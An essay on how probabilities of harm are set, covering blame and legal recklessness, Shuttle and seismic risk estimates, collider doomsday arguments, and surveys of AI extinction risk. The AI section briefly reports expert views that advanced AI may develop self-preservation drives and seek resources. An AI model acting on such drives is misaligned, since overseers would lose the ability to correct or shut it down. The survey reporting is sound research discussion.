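The other problem concerns what the agent is trying to do. Suppose Devin wants to blind his husband, Angel, by adding a chemical to Angel's contact lens solution. In one version, the only chemical he can find has a 10% chance of working. In the other, with the same effort, he finds one with a 60% chance. Placani and Broadhead argue that he is plausibly just as much to blame in both versions, because he makes the same decision and can't control which chemicals are for sale.

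They point out that this argument assumes luck cannot affect how much blame a person deserves. It also relies on Devin having no choice between the chemicals. If both had been on sale and he had picked the weaker one to give Angel a better chance of keeping his sight, he would seem somewhat less blameworthy.

The Devin case has little bearing on most industrial risks, because the managers are not trying to injure anyone. They accept a chance of injury in return for profit, and the size of the chance they knowingly accept is good evidence of how little they care about the neighbours. Their blame should therefore depend largely on their own credence. But like the driver with the bad brakes, they can also be at fault for forming that credence carelessly.

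### Negligence and recklessness in court

In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), English judges had to decide whether an honest belief excuses a careless act. Menlove had built a hayrick close to his neighbour's cottages. People warned him several times that it might catch fire, and he replied that he would "chance it". The hay caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, since he was not to blame for lacking the highest intelligence. The court rejected this test because a standard based on each person's judgement would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". It instead required the caution that a man of ordinary prudence would use.

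Criminal law often requires that a person be aware of the risk he imposes. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for state criminal law, a person is *reckless* if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. He is *negligent* if he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. For recklessness, the risk must also be large enough by some measure other than the person's own opinion, and that measure is hard to specify.

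Johnson begins with two cases in which the courts called the probability of harm "objective". Marjorie Knoller's conviction for murdering her neighbour depended partly on whether keeping her two dogs carried a "high probability of causing death". Sharan Williams left her two children with her boyfriend, who had no utilities at home and often used candles for light. The children died in a fire, and a Texas jury found her reckless. The state's highest criminal court ordered an acquittal and said that courts measure the probability and magnitude of the danger objectively.

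"Objective" cannot mean "given all the facts", since that would make every probability 0 or 1. In *Commonwealth v. Malone*, Malone put one bullet in a five-chamber revolver, aimed it at his friend and pulled the trigger three times, killing him on the third pull. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court put the probability of this outcome at "at least sixty per cent". Given all the facts, the probability that the gun would fire was 0 for each of the first two pulls and 1 for the third. Johnson adds that 60% is misleading unless Malone had committed in advance to three pulls. Otherwise there were three separate acts, with risks of 20%, 25% and about 33%.

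These are the probabilities for someone who knows what Malone knew, namely that there was one bullet and which chambers he had already tried. Johnson's proposal to use only the facts the defendant knew gives the same figures.

For the house fire, the calculation would start from a home lit by candles, assuming Williams knew about them, and leave out the fact that a fire would start that night. Most candlelit evenings end safely, so the probability would be low. For Knoller, the calculation would include whatever she had seen of her dogs' behaviour, and any false belief that they were harmless would not lower the probability.

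### Whose knowledge the law assumes

Johnson traces this formula to Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in *The Common Law* (1881) that the law judges a person's act by its tendency "under the circumstances known to him". Three years later, Holmes applied it as a judge in the case of a doctor who killed a patient by wrapping them in kerosene-soaked flannel. He refused to make liability depend on the doctor's "expectation of good results".

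The Model Penal Code uses Holmes's phrase in its definitions of recklessness and negligence. Elsewhere, as in its definition of criminal attempt, it uses "the circumstances as he believes them to be". Johnson infers from this difference that the drafters chose "known" deliberately. The Code's official commentary does not support him, since it says that negligence depends on the situation "as it actually existed" and recklessness on the actor's perceptions. Johnson regards this as a muddle that arose because people had forgotten the purpose of the phrase.

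His best evidence that the formula is workable is that American courts already apply it to police searches and arrests. In *Beck v. Ohio* (1964), the Supreme Court warned that if an officer's good faith were enough to justify an arrest, people would be secure "only in the discretion of the police". People who live near a dangerous plant have the same reason to reject its managers' confidence as the measure of its risk.

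Johnson also argues that a probability based on everything a person believes may not exist, because her beliefs can contradict each other. He imagines a driver who overtakes on a blind curve and thinks she is very unlikely to meet another car. She also knows that she meets about 20 oncoming cars on this ten-minute drive and that overtaking takes about 20 seconds. If the cars arrive at random, the probability of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−2/3), or about 49%. A jury cannot accept both her estimate and the facts that imply 49%. Known facts cannot contradict each other, because they are all true.

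Alexander and Ferzan object that people often know too little for the formula to produce a figure. In their example, David's broken speedometer makes him believe he is driving at 80 miles per hour when he is going at 50. They ask how anyone could derive a probability of harm from what David knows, since he does not know his speed. Johnson answers that a jury can estimate a risk from what David does know. He knows what the dial reads, that speedometers are usually accurate, what the speed limit is and whether other cars are passing him, and he can see how fast the road is going by.

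The formula still relies on common experience, so a jury could hold people responsible for things they never knew. Johnson adopts a solution from the legal scholar Warren Seavey, in which the jury presumes that the defendant knew what other members of her community know, but she can present evidence that she did not. Knoller's jury could therefore assume that she knew as much about dogs as her neighbours did unless she showed otherwise.

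The formula handles Clifford's shipowner well. He knew that his ship was old and that he had decided against an overhaul, while his trust in Providence would not count as knowledge. The formula works less well for the builder who dug a ditch around a stranger, because he did not know that anyone was there. Johnson says that what a person should have believed matters only to the extent that it is connected to what she knew. If nothing the builder knew suggested that somebody might be nearby, he would be in the wrong only if he had a separate duty to look.

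Johnson's formula applies only to whether the act broke a rule. Under the Code, the jury decides separately, without calculating a second probability, whether the defendant deserves condemnation. It asks whether she ignored or missed the danger because she was insensitive to other people's interests or because she innocently failed to grasp what the facts meant.

The table gives the probability that seems to fit each question best and the main dissent.

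| Question | Probability needed | Main dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Was the act permissible? | What the evidence supports after reasonable inquiry | *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* uses objective risk, and Smith adds how abnormal the harm would be |
| Was the exposure itself a harm? | None, because a pure risk sets back no interest | Stefánsson uses the credence of an ideally informed reasoner |
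| How much blame does the imposer deserve? | The imposer's credence, checked against the evidence | Placani and Broadhead doubt that the size of the risk matters when someone intends the harm |
| Was the defendant negligent? | That of a person of ordinary prudence | Alexander and Ferzan reject liability for risks the defendant did not notice |
| Was the defendant reckless? | One based on the facts the defendant knew, together with awareness of the risk | Alexander and Ferzan use only the defendant's own estimate |

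## Published risk estimates for spacecraft, earthquakes and particle colliders

Courts mostly assess the size of a risk after someone has been hurt, but anyone who publishes a risk estimate has to choose whose probability to give before any harm occurs. For a rare disaster, there may be few past cases to count. NASA's managers, the American nuclear regulator and the physicists who reviewed particle colliders dealt with this in very different ways.

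### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the probability of losing a Shuttle and its crew on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

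A range safety officer studied earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's two boosters, and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed. Feynman thought this comparison was too harsh because it included the first flights of new designs, so he suggested lower rates for rockets more like the Shuttle's. He also pointed out that having two boosters roughly doubles the risk of a booster failure on each Shuttle flight.

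| Reference class | Failures per rocket | Failures per Shuttle flight |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier solid rockets | about 1 in 24 | about 1 in 12 |
| Mature designs | 1 in 50 | 1 in 25 |
| Mature designs, with special care over parts and inspection | perhaps below 1 in 100 | perhaps below 1 in 50 |

The top row is a count, and the other two are Feynman's judgement of how much better a mature and carefully built rocket would do. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per rocket was probably unattainable with the technology of the time, so even the most favourable class he would accept gave a risk far above the managers' estimate.

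NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no people. They wrote in a 1985 document that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it is close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials added that crewed programmes used engineering judgement instead of numerical probability. Putting crewed vehicles in a safer class than uncrewed ones is reasonable, but it does not explain the managers' figure, because the engineers whose judgement they appealed to had put the risk at 1 in 100.

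The engineers did not all agree with each other either. For a failure caused by the Shuttle's three main engines, Feynman reports these estimates:

- an independent engineer who advised NASA: 1 or 2 in 100
- engineers at NASA's Marshall centre: 1 in 300
- engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines: 1 in 10,000
- NASA management: 1 in 100,000

Feynman made a rough estimate of his own. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers had apparently fixed many of the faults, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this meant one surprise in 500 uses. The Shuttle had three engines but could survive some engine failures. He concluded that nobody could justify a figure below 1 in 500, even counting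 only unknown faults. Known but unsolved faults added to the risk.

Engineers therefore disagreed with each other, and the dispute was not simply between engineers and managers. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engine as well as anyone, and their figure was more than thirty times lower than Marshall's. They worked for the company that sold the engine, but Feynman's account does not show that this was why their figure was lower.

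It is also unclear whether anyone believed the figure of 1 in 100,000. Feynman suggested that NASA's managers may have given it to assure the government of success and keep their funding, or that they may have believed it, in which case they had hardly been talking to their own engineers. He thought the most serious consequence was that the figure encouraged ordinary citizens to fly on the Shuttle as if it were as safe as an airliner. Christa McAuliffe, one of the seven people killed on Challenger, was a schoolteacher.

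### What the flights showed

Before Challenger's last launch, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, and NASA officials treated those flights as evidence of safety. The evidence was weak, because even at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%. The record was only slightly more likely under the managers' lower figure.

A count of losses also left out the most useful information in the record. On several flights before a failed seal destroyed Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints, once to a third of their radius. In an experiment a seal had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. Similarly, if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under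 the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. Officials also relied on a formula for the depth of erosion, but it fitted the data so loosely that some measured depths were twice the predicted ones.

The Shuttle programme lost a second vehicle, Columbia, in 2003 and ended in 2011 after 135 flights. Two losses in 135 flights is a frequency of about 1 in 68. The table shows how likely exactly two losses would have been if every flight had carried the same risk.

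| Risk per flight | Probability of exactly two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00009% |

For practical purposes, the two losses rule out the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Two losses are about 260,000 times more likely if the risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated. Someone who had been 99.9% sure that the managers were right, and thought the engineers' figure was the only alternative, should have ended up more than 99% sure of the engineers' figure.

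The losses are much weaker evidence about which of the higher figures was right. The record fits 1 in 50 about as well as 1 in 100, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 5%. The losses also cannot show whether the managers were sincere, or whether an engineer who said 1 in 100 had good reasons for that figure in 1985.

The assumption of a constant risk is also false, because NASA kept changing the vehicle and the way it flew. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA analysis, used what was learned from 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at important milestones, beginning with the first launch. NASA's analysts put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. A 2013 journal article of the same name, from NASA's safety office, adds that the risk tended to change in steps instead of falling steadily. Sometimes it rose, for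 instance when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance.

If the risk really was 1 in 10 at the start, NASA had only about an 8% chance of reaching its 25th launch without a loss. But the recalculated figure relies on evidence that nobody had in 1981, including what investigators learned from both accidents. It is a well-informed observer's estimate now of how dangerous the early flights were, so it would be unfair to blame the managers of 1981 for not believing it. It is fair to criticize their successors in 1985, who had the rocket record, the eroded seals and the engineers' warnings, and still put the risk at 1 in 100,000.

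### Earthquakes at nuclear plants

Designers of a nuclear plant need to know how often the ground at the site will shake harder than a given level. In much of the United States, large earthquakes are so rare that nobody can determine this from the records, and competent seismologists interpret the limited evidence differently. Two major studies in the 1980s asked experts about the hazard at plants in the central and eastern states. According to *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the studies' average results differed significantly. The NRC, the Department of Energy and an electricity industry institute then sponsored a committee to recommend a better method. This committee, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), published its guidelines in 1997.

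A SSHAC study usually produces a *logic tree*, which sets out the choices experts disagree on and gives each option a weight. In an invented example, experts disagree about whether a nearby fault breaks all at once or in segments, and about which of two models predicts the shaking better. They give a weight of 0.3 to a single break and 0.4 to the model that predicts stronger shaking.

| Fault breaks | Shaking model | Weight | Years with shaking above the design level |
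|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Stronger | 0.12 | 10 in 10,000 |
| All at once | Milder | 0.18 | 4 in 10,000 |
| In segments | Stronger | 0.28 | 2 in 10,000 |
| In segments | Milder | 0.42 | 0.5 in 10,000 |

Each figure in the last column is the frequency if both assumptions in its row are true. The weights are credences about which assumptions are true. The weighted average, 2.7 in 10,000 a year, combines the two kinds of probability but does not show the twentyfold difference between the highest and lowest branches, so SSHAC studies report the whole distribution. The guidelines call the distribution's best estimate the *centre*, its shape around that estimate the *body*, and its upper and lower limits the *range*.

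### Who does what in a SSHAC study

The guidelines give each participant a role, because a scientist who has spent years defending a model is poorly placed to judge it against competing models. *Resource experts* explain particular data sets, and *proponent experts* argue for particular models. A *technical integration team* listens to both, evaluates the evidence and chooses the weights. A separate peer review panel follows the work throughout. The sponsor, often the company that owns the plant, commissions the study.

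The NRC recognises four levels of study, of increasing cost. A Level 3 study, which is common for nuclear sites, goes roughly as follows.

1. The team collects the data, models and methods that might matter. A first workshop identifies the important issues and the data that bear on them.
2. At a second workshop, proponents of rival models defend them against each other and against the team's questions.
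3. The team builds a preliminary logic tree, and analysts calculate which of its branches affect the hazard most.
4. At a third workshop, the team defends its preliminary choices, and the review panel challenges them.
5. The team revises the tree, and the analysts calculate the final hazard.
6. The team documents its reasons in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the analysis. The panel then writes a letter stating whether the team considered the relevant evidence and followed the process.

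A Level 4 study may use individual evaluators instead of a team, with a facilitator who combines their judgements. Levels 1 and 2 are simpler. The aim is the same at every level, but a regulator can be more confident that the larger studies have achieved it.

Experts in this process are supposed to learn from each other and change their minds, whereas a conventional survey assumes they already have answers that only need to be drawn out. The team also has what the NRC, in its 2012 guidance, calls "intellectual ownership" of the result, meaning that its members must be willing and able to explain every weight.

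Some of the rules guard against bias. People who have seen an initial number tend to stay too close to it, so the 2018 guidelines recommend that analysts show only the relative strength of shaking in early results, not the absolute values. The danger of bias is greater if the sponsor has already picked a reactor design that regulators have approved for a certain level of shaking, because everyone then knows which answer would be convenient.

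### From the community's views to defensible interpretations

In 1997 the committee said that a study should represent the centre, body and range of the views that the larger informed technical community would hold if it carried out the study itself. It counted experts as informed only if they had full access to the project's data and had taken part in the whole process. Most of the community met neither condition, so the team had to work out what other specialists would think if they did.

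This is a reasonable observer defined in unusual detail. It has the project's database as evidence, the profession's expertise, and the length of the study to think. The committee asked for the spread of views that such observers would hold, rather than picking one starting point for them.

Many readers ignored the word "informed" or took it to mean "expert". The NRC reports that some thought a SSHAC study was a kind of opinion poll. In 2012 the NRC therefore replaced the community's views with the "technically defensible interpretations" of the data. The team must still consider what the wider community has proposed, but it no longer has to describe its result as that community's distribution.

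The NRC presents this as a clarification, and most studies would probably come out the same, but the two wordings could give different answers. Suppose a team thinks two models are both defensible and the data favour the newer one, but predicts that most seismologists, even after months with the same data, would prefer the older one because they trained on it. If the team is trying to represent the informed community, it should give the older model most of the weight, whereas if it is representing defensible interpretations, it can give more weight to the newer one on the merits. In the second case, the published probability is more clearly the team's own, and its authority depends less on how many people would agree.

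The new wording also makes it important who decides what is defensible. The NRC tells teams to leave out models they consider indefensible, rather than include them at a very low weight to look thorough. It warns that low-weight branches can have unintended effects on the result. In the invented example, adding a model that puts the frequency at 100 in 10,000, with a weight of 1%, raises the average from 2.7 to 3.7 in 10,000. If the model is baseless, that increase is an error. But experts have sometimes dismissed ideas that later turned out to be right, and a distribution that covers only the models the team finds defensible omits the chance that the team has misjudged which ones those are. The NRC does warn that experts' distributions tend to be too narrow, which is a related problem.

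The 2018 guidelines state that there is no quantitative test of whether a study team has captured the right distribution, and that confidence has to come from the process and the review panel. Checking a study against later earthquakes would take a very long time. If 100 plants each had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of shaking beyond a given level, fifty years of records would contain an average of half an occurrence. If the true chance were three times as high and the sites were independent, there would still be a 22% probability of seeing none.

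The committee promised only that a well-run study would give stable results. A National Academies panel that reviewed the guidelines stressed that they were not a defence of the probabilistic approach itself. Stability is worth having after two large studies have disagreed, but a stable figure can still be wrong. Budnitz (1998) and the rest of the committee thought their procedural principles would apply well beyond earthquakes. The principles would transfer most easily to fields that, like seismology, have rival models, shared data and enough independent specialists to fill a review panel.

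### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Particle physicists had to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened and that most of them considered impossible. In 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, press reports suggested that it might destroy the planet. The laboratory's director asked four physicists, Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek, to look into it. They published their findings as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000).

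They considered three scenarios. The collider might make a black hole, or it might shift empty space into a more stable state, which would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light. It might also make a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet could attract and absorb one nucleus after another until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter.

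Busza and his colleagues found that the collider fell very far short of the conditions needed to create a black hole. They discussed strangelets at greatest length. These could cause a disaster only if large ones were stable, medium-sized ones lasted long enough to grow, the stable ones had a negative charge, and the collider produced strangelets in the first place. Busza and his colleagues gave reasons to think each of these conditions unlikely.

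They also argued from experience. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, some at higher energies than the collider's. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist in its present form. This argument uses natural collisions as its reference class, so it assumes they are similar enough to those in the collider. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up inside the Moon before it could do harm, while one made in a collider could be almost at rest.

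In *Will Relativistic Heavy-Ion Colliders Destroy Our Planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) tried to avoid that assumption by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of the resulting strangelets would be slow enough to drift into stars and make them explode, but astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. Dar and his colleagues used this to derive an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the probability that the collider would cause a catastrophe.

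Cosmic rays are weaker evidence about the second scenario, because it would have left no observers. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?*, tried to avoid this problem by using the date when the Earth formed. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they inferred that natural catastrophes of this sort happen less than once in a billion years.

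### Kent's objection to the bounds

In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2004) argued that these bounds were much less reassuring than they sounded. About six billion people were alive at the time, so a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone corresponds to an expected 120 deaths, and the most cautious bound that Busza and his colleagues gave corresponds to 60,000. Few people would let a laboratory run an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and these figures exclude future generations.

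Kent compared the bounds with policy on radiation. He calculated that, even on assumptions very tolerant of risk, the probability of catastrophe would have to be no higher than about 1 in 1,000 trillion a year to be consistent with that policy. Dar and his colleagues' bound, spread over ten years of operation, is two million times higher than that limit.

However, Dar and his colleagues had shown only that the probability was *at most* 2 in 100 million on the astronomical evidence, and they did not think it was that high. Busza and his colleagues relied mainly on their theoretical reasons for excluding a disaster. Kent accepted that those reasons were a separate part of the case. He objected to the claim that the bounds were enough without them, which Busza and his colleagues made at first and later dropped. He seems clearly right about that, since someone who doubts the theory has only the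 bound to rely on.

He also wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk before a project starts, and to involve experts who have no stake in it. Wit Busza led one of the experiments at the Brookhaven collider. That role does not make his physics wrong, but people who cannot follow the physics have to rely partly on who is vouching for it.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published its own review before starting the more powerful Large Hadron Collider. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice, Mangano and colleagues, most of whom worked at CERN, calculated that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's experimental programmes. Physicists also expect any tiny black hole to evaporate at once, but nobody has observed this. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered what would happen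 without evaporation in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (2008). Cosmic rays would then also make stable black holes, and very dense stars would trap some of them, which would consume the stars from within. Because astronomers know of very old stars of this type, Giddings and Mangano concluded that such black holes pose no significant risk. Their argument improved on the earlier one because it does not depend on the theory of evaporation.

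### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety argument gives the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. Readers want to know the probability of disaster, and an argument can be unsound. Its theory may be false, its model may leave something out, or somebody may have made a slip in the calculation. Write X for the disaster and A for the claim that the argument is sound. The rules of probability then give:

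Pr(X) = Pr(X given A) × Pr(A) + Pr(X given not A) × Pr(not A)

Suppose physicists show that the risk is 1 in a billion if their argument is sound. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The reader's probability is:

(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The result is a thousand times higher than the physicists' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a lower figure from the physicists would hardly change it. Most of the observer's 1% for the new plant likewise came from doubt about the test. With eight billion people alive, the reader's probability corresponds to 8,000 expected deaths, and the physicists' figure to eight.

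A careful argument could plausibly have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The American designers of the bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were among the best physicists in the world at weapons design, but they expected about six megatons and got fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Ord and his colleagues also use the rate at which journals retract papers as a rough guide to how often published arguments fail.

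The weakest input is the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A flaw in an argument for safety only returns the reader to whatever probability they would have given without it, and nobody has a good way to measure that. A physicist who would have said 1 in a billion on general grounds gets a total of about 1 in a billion, while one who would have said 1 in a million gets about 2 in a billion. The formula shows only that someone who accepts the physicists' figure must either be almost certain of the argument or have other reasons to think a disaster very unlikely.

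The same reasoning doesn't make every harmless activity look dangerous, as critics may worry it would, because some activities have a safety record that doesn't depend on a theory. People have baked billions of loaves of bread without a global disaster, so a possible flaw in our reasons for thinking baking safe doesn't justify giving the next loaf a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. The cosmic-ray argument is meant to give colliders a similar record, so it depends heavily on whether natural collisions are similar enough to those in the machine.

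A second argument can help more than a more precise version of the first. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the reader's probability in the example falls to about 2 in a billion. But independence is hard to establish. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that would undermine both arguments, such as an error about how particles behave at high energies, the reader's probability is still about 1 in 10 million.

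The Large Hadron Collider has been colliding particles since 2009 without causing a catastrophe, but this is almost no evidence about whether the physicists or their more cautious readers had the more accurate risk estimate. Someone who began equally confident in a total risk of 1 in a billion and a total risk of 1 in a million should now be 50.000025% confident in the lower figure.

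## Surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe

Physicists could use cosmic rays to put an upper bound on the risk from a collider. Nobody has a comparable calculation for advanced AI, so most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from asking people for their estimates. Each answer is the credence that one person was willing to state, but readers tend to treat the average or median as what a reasonable observer would believe. Few of the people asked work for the companies that build the most capable systems, so their answers are mostly not the credences of those who impose the risk, unlike the figures that heads of those companies give in interviews.

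### What AI researchers answer

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) wrote in October 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part, and 15% did. They asked each respondent about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using one of three wordings assigned at random.

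| Respondents gave the probability that this outcome results from | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The mean in the top row is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. The middle 90% of those 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

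The top two rows are inconsistent. An extinction that happens because people cannot control advanced AI is also an extinction that AI advances cause, so it cannot be more probable. Yet the group asked about the narrower event gave a mean answer 3.2 percentage points higher, a gap that chance would rarely produce between groups this large. No individual was inconsistent, because nobody saw both questions. But the words "inability to control" apparently reminded respondents of a danger that the general wording did not.

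Grace and colleagues acknowledge such effects and cite an extreme case. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked, and were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of some rare events. Grace and colleagues also say that, as far as they know, their own respondents have no special skill at forecasting.

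AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. One in ten of the people invited replied, and 1,580 of them qualified for the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%. He asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers.

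The reasonable observer in a seismic hazard study has a shared database and months to study it, but the observer behind these figures is barely specified. Respondents used whatever evidence and starting assumptions they had, and their expertise was in building AI, which is only part of the subject of the question.

### Changing who answers

A survey's result can depend more on who is asked than on anything they are told. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* surveyed people at a Harvard event on the subject, using almost the same question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, so the gap has several possible causes.

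For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts in late 2025 for a *Delphi study*, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and, for each, divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. If organisations and governments adopt pragmatic safeguards, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

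These figures look far more alarming than those of Grace and colleagues, but they are about a different event. Here "catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths, intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, or more than $100 billion in losses, an amount that a single severe hurricane can cause.

The 24 figures also cannot be combined into a total, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs both under dangerous capabilities and under weapons and cyberattacks. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if every catastrophe fell into several categories at once, the total might be little more than the largest single figure.

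Saeri and colleagues state in a footnote that their values are averages of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. The 95% interval around the 21.5% average, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely they measured the panel's average, not where the true risk probably lies.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe). He asked how far they agreed with various statements instead of asking for probabilities, and found two clusters of belief. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, think that catastrophic risks are overstated and expect that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. Those in the other expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

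The respondents who were least worried were also least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Field suggests that unfamiliarity contributes to low concern. The cause could also run the other way, since people who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. Only 9% of his respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and they knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. An expert observer's estimate of the risk would therefore depend on which kind of expertise counts.

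### Experts and superforecasters

One alternative is to ask *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over a few months or years, mostly in politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with specialists for a tournament lasting several months. It offered prizes for persuading each other, but few of them changed their minds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less.

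The gap was similar for a lesser disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' median probability of this happening by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was about 2%.

To find out why, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were very concerned (*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*). *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the probabilities as 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group. The concerned group gave weight to cases of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly.

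The superforecasters' record on AI is less impressive than their general record. The tournament also included questions about how quickly AI would improve. On average, superforecasters gave a probability of 9.7% to the progress that then occurred, while the specialists gave it 24.6%, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Underestimating progress does not show that their extinction forecasts were wrong, but anyone who gave extinction a low probability partly because they expected slow progress now has a reason to revise it.

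In the Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the same people repeatedly answer questions about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. A chart of everyone's best guess would therefore show much less uncertainty than the experts have.

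The project also provides a clear example of one kind of probability being reported as another. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported that experts gave a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most resembled that scenario. After a reader objected, it corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*. The forecast share can differ greatly from the scenario's probability. For example, an expert who is sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario gives no chance to a majority choosing it.

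Other figures from the panel are conditional. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts assuming rapid AI progress put a probability of about 25% on two more of the world's eight largest democracies becoming authoritarian by 2040. The overall probability also depends on how likely rapid progress is and how likely the experts think this outcome is without it.

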